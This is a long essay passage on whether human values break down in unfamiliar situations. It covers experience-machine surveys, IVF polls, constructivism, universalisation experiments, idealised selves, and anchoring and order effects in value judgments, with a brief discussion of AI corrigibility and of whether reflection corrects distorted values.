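| *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* | Nozick's original offer | 79 students | 84% |
| de Brigard | Leave the machine, real life not described | 24 students | 54% |
| de Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 students | 13% |
| de Brigard | Leave the machine for a rich artist's life | 24 students | 50% |
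| *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* | Stranger with half a life in each, happier in the machine | About 80 students | 45% |
| Weijers | Own choice, clearer description | 140 US adults | 58% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 US adults | 32% |
| Rowland | Stranger with half a life in each, equally happy in both | 81 people online | 90% |

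Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which, according to the encyclopedia, severely undermines the study. But when asked to explain their choice, only one of the 73 people said that it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, we would also expect them to have split about evenly between the two boxes. A better objection is that people give up no happiness by choosing reality when happiness is equal, so even someone who thinks reality is probably worthless has reason to choose it in case it has value. Rowland's result shows that very many people give reality some weight, but not how much.

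So part of the original reaction survives, since almost everyone prefers a real life to an equally happy unreal one. People disagree much more when choosing reality means giving something up, and their answers then depend on what else they would lose and how the question describes the machine. In another experiment that the encyclopedia reports, Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gave the same kind of pleasure, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. The encyclopedia points out that the two offers are not equivalent, because a pill leaves people in contact with the world.

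These results give the unfamiliarity reply only limited support. None of the participants had ever lived in an experience machine, and asking them to imagine that they had doesn't make them familiar with it. The studies show that people's verdicts depend partly on which option they see as the status quo. This may be a bias they would correct on reflection, or the kind of instability that a crash region would produce. The comparison with familiar cases counts against a crash, because the electricity customers were also strongly attached to what they had, and nobody thinks that choosing an electricity tariff is beyond the reach of human values.

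*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) considers users of virtual worlds such as Second Life, who have some real experience of virtual life and find meaning and fulfilment there. In his 2018 survey, Weijers likewise found that people with more interest in virtual reality were more willing to enter the machine. Both findings fit the unfamiliarity reply, but people who like virtual worlds are also the most likely to seek them out. Weijers also tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, and called this "fishing". People who had felt depressed during the past week were more willing to enter too, although depression probably hadn't made them more familiar with the machine.

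### A baby in 1978

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, went from a thought experiment to a common treatment. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought making "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978. Gallup polled Americans the next month and found 60 percent in favour of IVF and 28 percent opposed. In 2024, 82 percent told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable and 10 percent said it was wrong.

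The three polls asked different questions, so they do not measure a single trend, but they make it hard to believe that the early objections were convictions most people would keep. Long acquaintance with children conceived this way cannot explain much of the support, because it was already there within weeks of the first birth, when hardly any of the people polled could have met such a child. By then people had learned that a healthy baby was possible, and some of the earlier fear had been that it was not.

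One objection, to destroying embryos created through IVF, did not fade. In 2024, 49 percent of Americans called the practice acceptable and 43 percent called it wrong. This looks like an ordinary moral controversy, closely related to the one over abortion, and explaining it does not require a crash.

IVF is a fairly easy case for the unfamiliarity reply. The method was new, but it led to a baby with parents, which people already knew how to value. A technology that divides people in two or lets them adjust their own guilt has no such familiar result. The polls are good evidence that a strong first reaction can be mistaken, but much weaker evidence about changes that affect the people doing the judging.

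### Machery's warning about unusual cases

In 2017 the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that people's judgments about many of the cases philosophers use are unreliable, and that philosophers should usually suspend judgment about such cases. He drew on experiments in which verdicts varied with people's culture and other characteristics, or with how the experimenters presented the case. He attributed much of the unreliability to three features of the cases: they are unusual, they separate things that go together in everyday life, and they include vivid details that are irrelevant to the question but affect people's answers.

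Some critics reply that many philosophical cases are fairly ordinary, so Machery's argument threatens everyday judgment too. Others say that philosophers rely more on arguments about a case than on their immediate reaction to it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe later reviewed the experiments and found the judgments surprisingly stable across different groups and situations. If Knobe is right, Machery has less instability to explain.

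Another reply is that trained philosophers judge such cases better than the public does. Löhr tested this in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) and found little support for it. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, among the participants who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the laypeople had ignored part of the description or added to it.

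Skeptics about crash regions can use Machery's argument to dismiss a good deal of evidence. If reactions to duplicate creatures in a computer game are unreliable because the case is odd, they are weak evidence of how people would handle such creatures after living alongside them. But the argument also comes close to Bakker and Dai's view, since it implies that people's judgment is good only in roughly the circumstances where they acquired it. Philosophers can suspend judgment about a thought experiment, but people will have to decide whether to use the technology once it exists.

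Which side Machery's argument favours depends on which of the three features causes most of the instability. If it is unusualness, the unfamiliarity reply should hold up well, because a situation stops being unusual when people live in it. Living in it also replaces the storyteller's details with real ones. But familiarity does not rejoin what a technology has separated. The experience machine separates enjoying a friendship from having a friend, and the two would still be separate after forty years in the machine. People would still have to decide how much each is worth, however used to the machine they were. If this separation causes most of the instability, Machery's argument supports the crash claim more than it supports the skeptics.

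### Judging from inside or from afar

The main objection to the unfamiliarity reply is that getting used to something can change the person judging it without making them a better judge. Carlsmith describes people who come to prize the bliss a machine gives them once they are inside it. Their unease would have faded, as the reply predicts, but their approval might be no better evidence than the approval of someone brainwashed into caring about paperclips.

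Dai and other researchers argued over a related problem in 2018, after Dai proposed in a post that an AI should ultimately answer to idealised people, simulated humans living together in a safe, familiar environment where nobody could manipulate them. One researcher replied that the people in a new situation might well judge it better than idealised people reasoning about it from far away. The researcher gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he volunteered to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but knowing this had not led him to reject it.

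The same researcher used Dai's comparison with classifiers to argue against the proposal. If people judge badly in situations far from what they know, then simulated people in a sheltered environment should judge the unfamiliar outside world badly.

Another researcher answered that idealised people need not stay sheltered, because they can choose to have any experience they think would improve their views. Dai agreed, and added that idealised people, unlike real ones, would not have to face strange new situations before they were ready. The researcher who had raised the objection withdrew it.

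This settles less than it seems to. Idealised people who may choose their experiences still have to decide which ones will improve their judgment before having them. Waterboarding is an easy case, because Hitchens could stop, recover and compare his view with the one he had held the day before. Someone who enters an experience machine for life and forgets having chosen it cannot make that comparison. The first researcher also noted later that idealised people might decline to be waterboarded even if the experience mattered for the decision. If they may avoid anything unpleasant, they could remain ignorant of what they have to judge.

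The dispute is some reason to ask both insiders and outsiders. When the two groups disagree, researchers need other ways to tell whether the insiders have learned something or only stopped caring.

### Telling fading strangeness from habituation

People who change their minds because they have learned something can often say what it was, and an outsider who hears it should move at least partway towards their view. For example, the news that IVF had produced a healthy baby could sway people who had never had the treatment. If insiders can only tell outsiders to try it, habituation is a more likely explanation, though not a certain one, because Hitchens's lesson was also hard to learn from a description.

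Learning also tends to be selective, so people who get to know a technology should drop the objections that depended on mistakes and keep the others. Opinion on IVF fits this pattern, since the treatment is widely accepted but people still disagree about embryos. Habituation is less selective. People who had merely got used to experience machines might also stop minding one whose owner was secretly changing their political opinions. Researchers can test for this by asking insiders about bad versions of the technology as well as good ones.

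An experiment could check the same thing with a control group. In the inheritance game described earlier, some players could live for six weeks under a rule that nearly everyone had called unjust beforehand, such as giving the whole estate to the heir who shouts loudest. If their approval of that rule rises as much as other players' approval of three shares or four, exposure alone is probably causing the increase in both groups.

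It also helps to ask people again after they have spent time away from the technology. Someone who has stopped noticing a bad smell in a room will notice it again after a holiday, but someone who has learned that the smell is harmless will still know that. Former users should therefore be questioned too, including those who left because they disliked the technology. A survey of current Second Life users leaves out everyone who tried it and quit, so it overstates how much familiarity wins people over.

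## Extending values by deliberation

The construction reply can start from the same premise as Bakker and Dai, that evolution left people with a loose collection of desires suited to particular surroundings. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai's July 2026 essay, one participant concluded from this that nobody has "true values" that settle what is good in every situation. On this view, people mostly act on values they already have in familiar circumstances, but in unfamiliar ones they construct values "at runtime", a programming term for while a program is running. Many questions about how to extend a value then have no existing answer, and people can choose one.

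If this is right, a classifier is a poor model of someone facing a new moral question. A classifier can mislabel a photograph of a cat because the photograph shows a cat whether or not the classifier recognises it. But if nobody has yet worked out what a divided heir should inherit, a person with no ready answer hasn't made a mistake.

This reply draws on constructivism, the philosophical view that moral truths result from practical reasoning and do not exist independently of anyone who values things. In 2003 the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that moral concepts name the solutions to practical problems. "Justice", for example, names whatever solves the problem of how people who live together should share the benefits and burdens. On this view, a new technology gives people new problems to solve, and an unsolved problem does not show that the concept of justice has broken down.

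Constructivists disagree about how much guidance people can count on. Korsgaard argues, following Kant, that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. If the argument works, no extension of our values may cross certain limits, however strange the situation. Sharon Street thinks no particular values follow from being an agent. She holds that a judgment about what to do is correct if it survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other values, so a perfectly consistent Caligula who wanted above all to torture people would be making no mistake. Street's view leaves open whether a person's other values are enough to settle a new case. Korsgaard's sets a minimum, but people still have to decide which new beings it protects.

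### Five ways to extend a value

When people extend a value to a new case, they often begin with an analogy. In 1928 the US Supreme Court ruled that government agents could tap telephone lines without a warrant because they had not entered anyone's home. Justice Louis Brandeis disagreed and compared a telephone call to a sealed letter, which already had legal protection. In 1967 the Court revised the principle and held that the Constitution protects people and not just places. Deliberation took 39 years to produce an extension that Americans could accept.

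Sometimes people have to divide a concept. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Surrogacy separated the two roles, and in 1993 the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether a child's legal mother was the woman who had provided the egg or the woman who had carried the child. The court found that both had a claim under existing law, and chose the one who had intended to raise the child. English law instead treats the woman who gives birth as the legal mother. Two societies with similar values extended the same concept in different ways, and both still understand what mothers are for.

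Another method is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same thing, which can produce a rule where none exists. When reasons don't settle a choice, people can also commit to one option. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued in several papers, including one on hard choices in 2017, that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Someone torn between careers in law and philosophy can test this by imagining a slightly higher salary in law. If the two careers were exactly equal, the extra money would decide the matter, but usually it doesn't. Chang thinks the person can then commit to one career and so create a new reason to pursue it. Commitment can create such a reason only when the other reasons leave the choice open, so nobody can make cruelty right by committing to it.

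### The new fishing hook

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether people judge new cases by asking "What if everyone did that?" Taken literally, the question would make it wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone became one. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that people imagine everyone feeling free to do it. Most people don't want to be dentists, so that freedom is harmless.

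In the main experiment, participants read about 20 holidaymakers who fish in the same lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use the hook. Some participants read that nobody else was interested, and others read that everybody else wanted to use it but had decided not to for the sake of the fish. In both versions, John knows he will be the only one using it, so he will do no harm, and the community has no rule against the hook. Yet 76 percent of participants found it acceptable for John to use it when nobody else was interested, and only 44 percent did when everybody else was.

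The participants who objected might just have been copying the restraint of the other holidaymakers. Levine and colleagues checked this by keeping the restraint the same and changing the consequences. When more than five users would destroy the fish, 51 percent approved of John's using the hook. When the hook would do no damage however many people used it, 93 percent approved. In another version, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that could ruin the fishing but not his own business. Approval still fell from 71 to 42 percent when many others were interested, so participants were not thinking only of what John himself could lose.

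Levine and colleagues express the method as a formula for the chance that someone finds an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × [U(0) − U(n)] + β))

U(0) is how well things go for everybody if nobody acts, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people act. The number τ measures how strongly the difference between them affects the judgment, and β measures a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. With τ = 1 and β = 0, an act has a 12 percent chance of approval if everyone would be 2 units worse off were all the interested people to do it, and an 88 percent chance if everyone would be 2 units better off.

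Most people do not seem to judge this way. When the same participants judged John's choice six times, with a different number of interested people each time, 55 percent always approved and 18 percent always disapproved. The remaining 27 percent changed their answers, mostly once there were enough interested people to destroy the fish. Levine and colleagues fitted the formula to these participants only. They also tested children aged 4 to 11 with a story about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Children who heard that every other child wanted a stone too were less likely to approve. But of the 180 children who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite one.

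The experiments are good evidence that a sizeable minority of people can judge a case they have no rule for, and come away with a rule they could use again. But the case was not very strange, because although the hook was new, everyone in the story agreed that a lake without fish is a bad outcome. People can apply the formula only if they already know how good or bad each outcome is, and in a crash region they may not. Levine and colleagues excluded 394 of the 1,000 people recruited for the main experiment because they failed questions about the story, so many people had trouble with even this simple case, or at least didn't pay attention to it.

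In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) groups this method with two others that treat morality as a kind of agreement. In those two, people ask what they would agree to if they could negotiate, or what "we" should do together. Both questions are useful when it is clear who belongs to the group. A creature inside a computer game has nothing to offer its player and may not know that the player exists, so someone has to decide whether it belongs to the group before asking what the group would agree to.

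### Dai's game

Dai's questions about a game that has evolved seemingly sentient creatures provide a harder test. One question mentions a seed, a number from which the program generates the entire game, so the same seed always produces the same creatures. The table applies the methods to each question.

| Question | Answers available | What they cost |
|---|---|---|
| May the player shut the game down? | No, by analogy with killing people. Yes, by analogy with killing animals painlessly. | "No" ties up a computer indefinitely. "Yes" lets someone end a whole species for convenience. |
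| May the player save it and resume later? | Yes, by analogy with a general anaesthetic. | The player decides for creatures who never agreed to it. |
| May the player save it and never resume? | No, because their lives are over. Yes, because nothing is lost. | If "no", a harmless pause becomes a killing when the player loses interest. If "yes", nobody dies as long as a file exists. |
| Is keeping the seed enough? | Yes, if keeping a saved file is enough. No, if the creatures' present state matters. | If "yes", writing down a number excuses ending any number of lives. If "no", someone must explain why a saved file is different. |
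| May the player shut down one copy if identical copies run elsewhere, or on the same machine? | Yes, if only unique lives count. No, if every copy counts. | If "yes", torturing a second copy adds nothing bad. If "no", a backup computer that repeats every step doubles the population. |
| What does the player owe the creatures? | Not to make them suffer needlessly. Perhaps also to make them happier. | A duty to make them happier could take over the player's life, or the world's computers. |

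Saving the game and never resuming it is hard to judge because human death has always meant both that experience stops and that nobody can restart it. In the game, experience can stop and still be restartable, so the two are separated, as the features of motherhood were. People could call one creature "stopped" and another "lost", but the player still wouldn't know which of the two made killing wrong. The Californian judges could at least consider what the adults had intended, but the player has no similar fact to rely on.

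One participant in the discussion of Dai's post tried to answer nearly everything with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the worst crime is to destroy something unique and irreplaceable. Under this principle, the player may save the game if somebody might eventually resume it, and may delete identical copies to free up resources. Dai replied with a counterexample in which two computers are cut off from each other, except that a creature in one can blow up the other for a small reward. Aaronson objects to destroying a mind because it deprives everyone else of irreplaceable knowledge. But this creature never had access to the knowledge in the other computer, so the principle gives it no reason to hold back. The participant answered that the principle made sense in many cases, but not in every imaginable one. Dai was inclined to go by the creatures' experiences instead,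 and to allow a shutdown only if the rest of their lives would contain more bad than good, but was "really unsure".

Constructivists would expect a discussion to move, as this one did, from a proposed rule to a counterexample to a more modest rule. This discussion ended before anyone had a rule they were confident enough to act on, but a few comments on a website are hardly a fair test of deliberation.

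The other two methods add little. If every player felt free to shut down such games, many populations would disappear. But how bad that would be depends on whether ten identical populations matter ten times as much as one, which was Dai's original question. A player could also commit to the creatures, as people do when they adopt a child, and so gain a reason to keep the game running. But a player who instead commits to a different use for the computer ends the creatures' lives, and surely needs a better justification than having made a commitment. Someone who chooses law over philosophy, by contrast, bears most of the consequences themselves.

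The methods give clear answers about saving and resuming and about needless suffering, but several answers to nearly everything else. People can live with several answers, as they do where English and Californian law differ on who counts as a mother, so having several is not yet a crash. The game would be a crash region if people who had known such creatures for years and argued about them at length still found the consequences of every answer unacceptable.

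### A self the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith's essay on idealised values raises a problem that applies even when deliberation reaches an answer. He imagines a version of himself, Galaxy Joe, with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing among tiny mirror-like machines that compute something no human concept covers. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. When Carlsmith is tempted to create a world of happy puppies instead, Galaxy Joe tells him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity". Carlsmith cannot tell whether Galaxy Joe has found something precious or has become an alien.

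Constructivists think the correct values are whatever good deliberation produces, so they can't answer by checking Galaxy Joe's values against a separate standard. Their answer depends on what counts as good deliberation, and Carlsmith finds problems with three ways of deciding that.

Carlsmith first considers what people would value if they had full information. Facts help someone who wants gin and is about to drink petrol, but they don't determine what people should want for its own sake. Information can also change people in ways they now distrust. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. He also imagines a bliss machine that changes people by affecting the brain in the same way as travel or romantic love, only more strongly. A fully informed person would have read the novel and tried the machine, and might end up with different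 values depending on which came first.

People could instead use the kind of deliberation they already favour. But they are often as torn about how to deliberate as about what to value. And if their present preferences decide which kind of deliberation to use, those preferences can never be mistaken, even those of someone who, in Carlsmith's example, would happily stare at a hypnotic pattern of pixels.

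That leaves the kind of deliberation people would favour after deliberating well, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select. This standard also rules out almost nothing, since even people who have been brainwashed can approve of the process afterwards.

A similar problem arises without galaxy-sized brains. In another philosopher's example, a woman cares deeply about the environment and about having a meaningful life. If she had full information and were perfectly consistent, she might become either a marine biologist or a violent eco-terrorist. Both ideal selves would develop from her present values, and each would be appalled by the other.

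### Choosing where discovery ends

Carlsmith concludes that people can discover what they value only up to a point, after which they have to create their values by choosing. A person's idealised selves can offer advice, but they have only the authority that the person gives them. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self and the process that led to it, even if every form of deliberation led to the same result.

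The philosopher who gave the environmentalist example similarly proposes that the actual woman should survey her ideal selves and decide which one to trust. The ideal selves could vote instead, but then most people would never know what they had reason to do, and might not want to do it if they found out. Letting the woman choose avoids that problem, but it gives the final decision to the least informed person involved.

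This answer removes one kind of crash. If someone has no verdict because several good options are open, choosing one is a sensible way to go on, as people do when they choose a career. Carlsmith also recommends some tolerance for disagreement among a person's possible ideal selves. None of the plausible ones wants to eat as many bricks as possible or to torture cats, so the person can learn a good deal from them even if these selves disagree about the rest. Similarly, the concept of baldness works well enough although nobody can say exactly how much hair a bald man may have.

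For the other kinds of failure, I think the answer mostly gives the crash a new name. Carlsmith says that a choice that creates values is in a sense infallible, but admits he has no worked-out account of what would stop it from being arbitrary. Someone who reads the novel before choosing will still choose differently from someone who reads it afterwards. The person in Schwitzgebel's spiral, who has turned down all concern for tomorrow, can also make a sincere choice. If that choice counts as creating new values, the disaster that follows is no longer a failure of values, but it still happens. Many of the choices at issue, such as which beings to create or how to alter the next generation, also affect others who had no part in making them.

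A participant in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* defended the idea of mistaken values by comparing deliberation to factorising an enormous number. After a hundred years of careful work, a person may still have missed a factor, or a hypnotist may have convinced them that the answer is 2 × 2. Another participant objected that a number's factors don't depend on what anyone thinks, whereas in constructivism there is no independent answer for deliberation to miss. The objection is fair, but constructivists still need a way to distinguish learning from hypnosis, and so far they have mostly relied on cases where the difference is already obvious to everyone.

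### Idealising by small steps

One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that people could improve themselves in small steps, with each version deciding how to produce the next, instead of making a giant leap like the one to Galaxy Joe. They might start by removing the risk of extinction and the most destructive conflicts, so that they could think about ethics without also having to prevent a catastrophe. Almost anyone would trust a rested, safer version of themselves to choose the next step. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable kind of idealisation to defer to.

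According to the reader, once people have fixed the most obvious problems, they face hard questions about which further changes are improvements. Even the first steps favour some values over others, because a person's desires conflict, and a change may strengthen one at the expense of the rest.

A chain of approvals is also weaker than it looks, because each version approves only the next one. The first version might be horrified by the hundredth, as Bostrom and Ord's repeated therapies suggest. If each step has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious mistake that nobody notices, the chance that a hundred steps introduce none is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. One precaution would be to show each proposed step to someone who has not changed since the beginning. But that person may not understand the later steps, and would then have to trust them blindly or stop the process.

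The calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected. Suppose instead that each round of reflection removes a fixed share of the existing error and adds a little new error. If it removes 20 percent and adds 1 unit, the total moves towards 5 units, because at that level the amount removed equals the amount added. If it removes only 2 percent, the total moves towards 50. Someone who starts with 10 units of error improves in the first case and gets worse in the second, even though they reflect sincerely in both.

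### Does reflection correct its own errors?

In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same end, just as water anywhere in a bathtub runs to the same drain. Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether human values have one, so that people who start with somewhat distorted values would still reach the right ones by reflecting.

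Dai was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that an AI only has to be roughly corrigible, meaning that it helps its overseers correct it, because it will then help people remove its remaining flaws. Dai pointed out that the overseers may have distorted values too. They may overrate the ideology of their time, reward moral certainty, avoid arguments against their own beliefs, or be careless about exotic new experiences. An AI that faithfully served such people would lead to a good result only if reflection tended to correct their values as well.

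Abram Demski, another AI researcher, guessed that the basin is broad in some directions and very narrow in others. People who are careful about how they think can start with many wrong opinions and still recover, because they can use their good habits of reasoning to find the bad ones. They improve if they remove mistakes faster than they add them, as in the calculation above. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and estimated that at most three people in the world were working full time on the relevant questions about AI.

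Another participant expected several stable endpoints. AI will help build the society people grow up in, which partly shapes their opinions, and AI in turn learns from those opinions. Over several generations, steps that each seemed cautious and beneficial could lead to very different futures, including one in which everyone has an electrode in the pleasure centre of their brain. As a tiebreaker, the participant suggested distrusting any change that would leave people unable to survive as hunter-gatherers. This would rule out the electrodes, but it would also count against people who depend on insulin, and it would not rule out fanaticism in healthy people.

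A third participant doubted that "true values" means anything unless reflection converges at least roughly. If it doesn't, proponents of the construction reply can't promise that deliberation leads to the right values, and Dai can't say that people have missed them. The participant suggested holding retreats where people reflect on their moral views, with surveys beforehand to see whether their starting points predict where they end up. Experiments on deliberation have measured something similar over short periods. Nate Soares, who also works on AI alignment, reportedly believes that different ways of deliberating do converge, but the person who passed this on hadn't had a chance to ask why.

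Some researchers have since become more hopeful. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), the researcher davidad argues that AI systems can now understand human values and reflect on themselves well enough that we are probably "in the right basin". He thinks the systems of 2026 are likely to develop in a good direction, but not that they would be flawless overseers.

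Dai took a much gloomier view in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), arguing that people have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy without realising how bad, and are easily misled by plausible arguments or flattery. More time to think won't be enough if the thinking is faulty. Dai has also warned that AI may make this worse, because developers can train it more easily in fields where answers are quick to check, such as mathematics, than in philosophy. Dai's main hope is that people have somehow made moral progress over a very long period, and may continue if they preserve the conditions for it and give nobody the power to stop it permanently. This is close to the construction reply, but with the warning that the construction could take far longer than developing the technology.

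The philosopher Toby Ord, who has proposed a "Long Reflection" before humanity makes irreversible choices, largely agreed. He was more confident that people will succeed if they remove the traps and allow enough time, ideally thousands of years. Dai worried that people can't remove the traps beforehand, because their flaws might lead them into the wrong basin early on, or collective overconfidence might make them stop too soon. Ord expected such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That may well be true of bad ideologies, which usually take years to spread, but a single reckless moment, with the means to act on it, is enough for Schwitzgebel's spiral.

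## What experiments show about deliberation

Ord hopes for thousands of years of reflection, but experiments on deliberation last from a few minutes to a weekend. They can still show how people respond when asked for a value they don't have ready, and how much the answer depends on things those people would call irrelevant.

Psychologists call such values constructed preferences. The idea grew out of gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They showed people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet might offer a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and the other a 33 percent chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price both. Of the 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where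 they had chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people use different methods to choose between bets and to price them. When choosing, they look mainly at the chance of winning, while when naming a price, they start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. If people had a stored value for each bet, choosing and pricing should have produced the same ranking.

### The price of an unpleasant noise

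*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec 2003) describes six experiments on where such values come from. Most used an annoying noise, because noises have no market price that participants could remember. In one, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mostly students, listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same question with 50 cents, and asked a third group nothing.

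Everyone then stated, nine times in all, the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Each time, a computer drew a random price. Participants who had asked for less heard the noise and received the computer's price, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

People who had first considered a price of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40, and those who had considered no price asked for 44. The groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of hearing the noise. Yet participants sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that an arbitrary number sets the general level and people then make choices that are consistent with it.

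Their explanation is that people start with a range of acceptable prices. An offer inside the range forces them to decide somehow, and they treat the decision as a precedent. Someone who agrees to pay $25 for an average wine will then pay more than $25 for a rare one, whether or not the first decision made sense.

Participants might have taken the first number as a hint about how harmful the noise was. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues had 90 students turn the first three digits of their social security numbers into a price, so that 678 became $6.78. The noises were now ten times as long. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those with numbers above it asked for $5.76.

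The same experiment produced path dependence. Half of the students priced the noises from shortest to longest and the other half from longest to shortest, so both halves priced the 300-second noise second. Students who had just priced a shorter noise wanted $5.56 for the 300-second one, and those who had just priced a longer noise wanted $3.65.

Competition did not remove the effect of the starting number either. In another experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to noises. Bids converged within each group, but the level differed between groups. Groups that had first considered a payment of $1 earned 59 cents per noise on average, against 8 cents for groups that had first considered 10 cents. Everyone in a group had started from the same number, so watching each other's bids could only reinforce its effect.

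The question people are asked can even affect whether they see an experience as pleasant. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same three researchers describe students who had the chance to hear one of them read poetry. Students who first considered paying to attend generally offered money, while those who first considered being paid generally demanded it. Both groups generally named larger amounts for longer readings.

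Other economists have found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that an arbitrary first number had very little influence on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis and other colleagues repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect. The 2003 figures are therefore probably too high.

Unfamiliarity does not seem to be the cause, so by the standard set out earlier this is not a crash. In their first experiment, Ariely and colleagues offered 55 business students wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. Students with social security numbers above the median offered to pay between 57 and 107 percent more than the others, depending on the product. In the noise experiment, the higher starting number raised prices by about 50 percent. The two figures are only roughly comparable because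 the starting numbers differed, but they are no evidence that people are more suggestible about a strange noise than about a keyboard.

People also kept some stable values. More than 95 percent of the business students valued the keyboard above a trackball, whatever their social security number. The starting number made no difference to how students in the 300-second experiment ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had spoiled. They knew roughly how bad the noise was, but not what that was worth in money. This helps the construction reply, which relies on such comparisons.

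### Why consistency proves little

Suppose courts one day have to award damages to people who were copied without permission. The first judge has no precedent and awards $10,000. Later judges award more for two copies and less for a copy that lasted only an hour, and after twenty years the awards form an orderly body of law. If the first judge had awarded $1 million, the later awards could have been just as orderly and a hundred times larger. A defender of the construction reply could call either outcome a successful extension.

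Consistent later verdicts are weak evidence that an extension is sound, because arbitrary extensions produce them too. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of sound extensions lead to consistent verdicts, and so do 90 percent of arbitrary ones. Someone who starts out thinking an extension is equally likely to be sound or arbitrary should, after twenty years of consistent verdicts, raise the probability that it is sound from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. Inconsistent verdicts would be more informative, since they would halve the odds that the extension is sound.

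A more useful test is to start several groups from different points and see whether they converge. In the noise experiments, they didn't. But an arbitrary starting point does no harm if people would accept any answer in the range, just as they would accept a rule to drive on either the left or the right. The copying awards would be a crash only if people later found them unacceptable and still couldn't agree on a better level.

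### Philosophers and the trolley

Most participants in these experiments had little practice at examining their values. Professional philosophers have a lot, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether this practice protects them from order effects. One comparison used the two trolley cases described earlier, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, and in Push, someone pushes a man in front of it to save the five.

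People who read Push first tended to condemn both acts about equally, while those who read Switch first tended to accept diverting the boxcar but still condemn the push. The order affected philosophers, including those with doctorates who specialised in ethics, as much as everyone else.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect philosophers' principles. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Among philosophers who had read Switch first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had read Push first. Some of them had apparently picked a principle to fit verdicts that the order had helped to produce. Reflective equilibrium involves deliberately fitting principles to verdicts, so this would be a serious problem for the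 method.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), repeated the test with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. To try to remove the effect, they told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first trolley case.

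Instructions to reflect changed people's judgments: 39 percent of those who received them rated the two trolley cases as morally equal, compared with 54 percent of the others. But the order in which people saw the cases affected both groups just as much. It also affected philosophers just as much when they knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they had already held a stable opinion about it.

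The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster that would otherwise kill 800 people. One response would certainly save 200, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Some participants instead read that 600 people would die under the first response, which is the same outcome. Among philosophers, 79 percent took the gamble when they read about deaths and only 32 percent when they read about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

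The effect on principles did not replicate in the 2015 study, where 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 62 percent did after reading the other case first. So there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on particular cases, but only mixed evidence that it affects the principles they draw from them.

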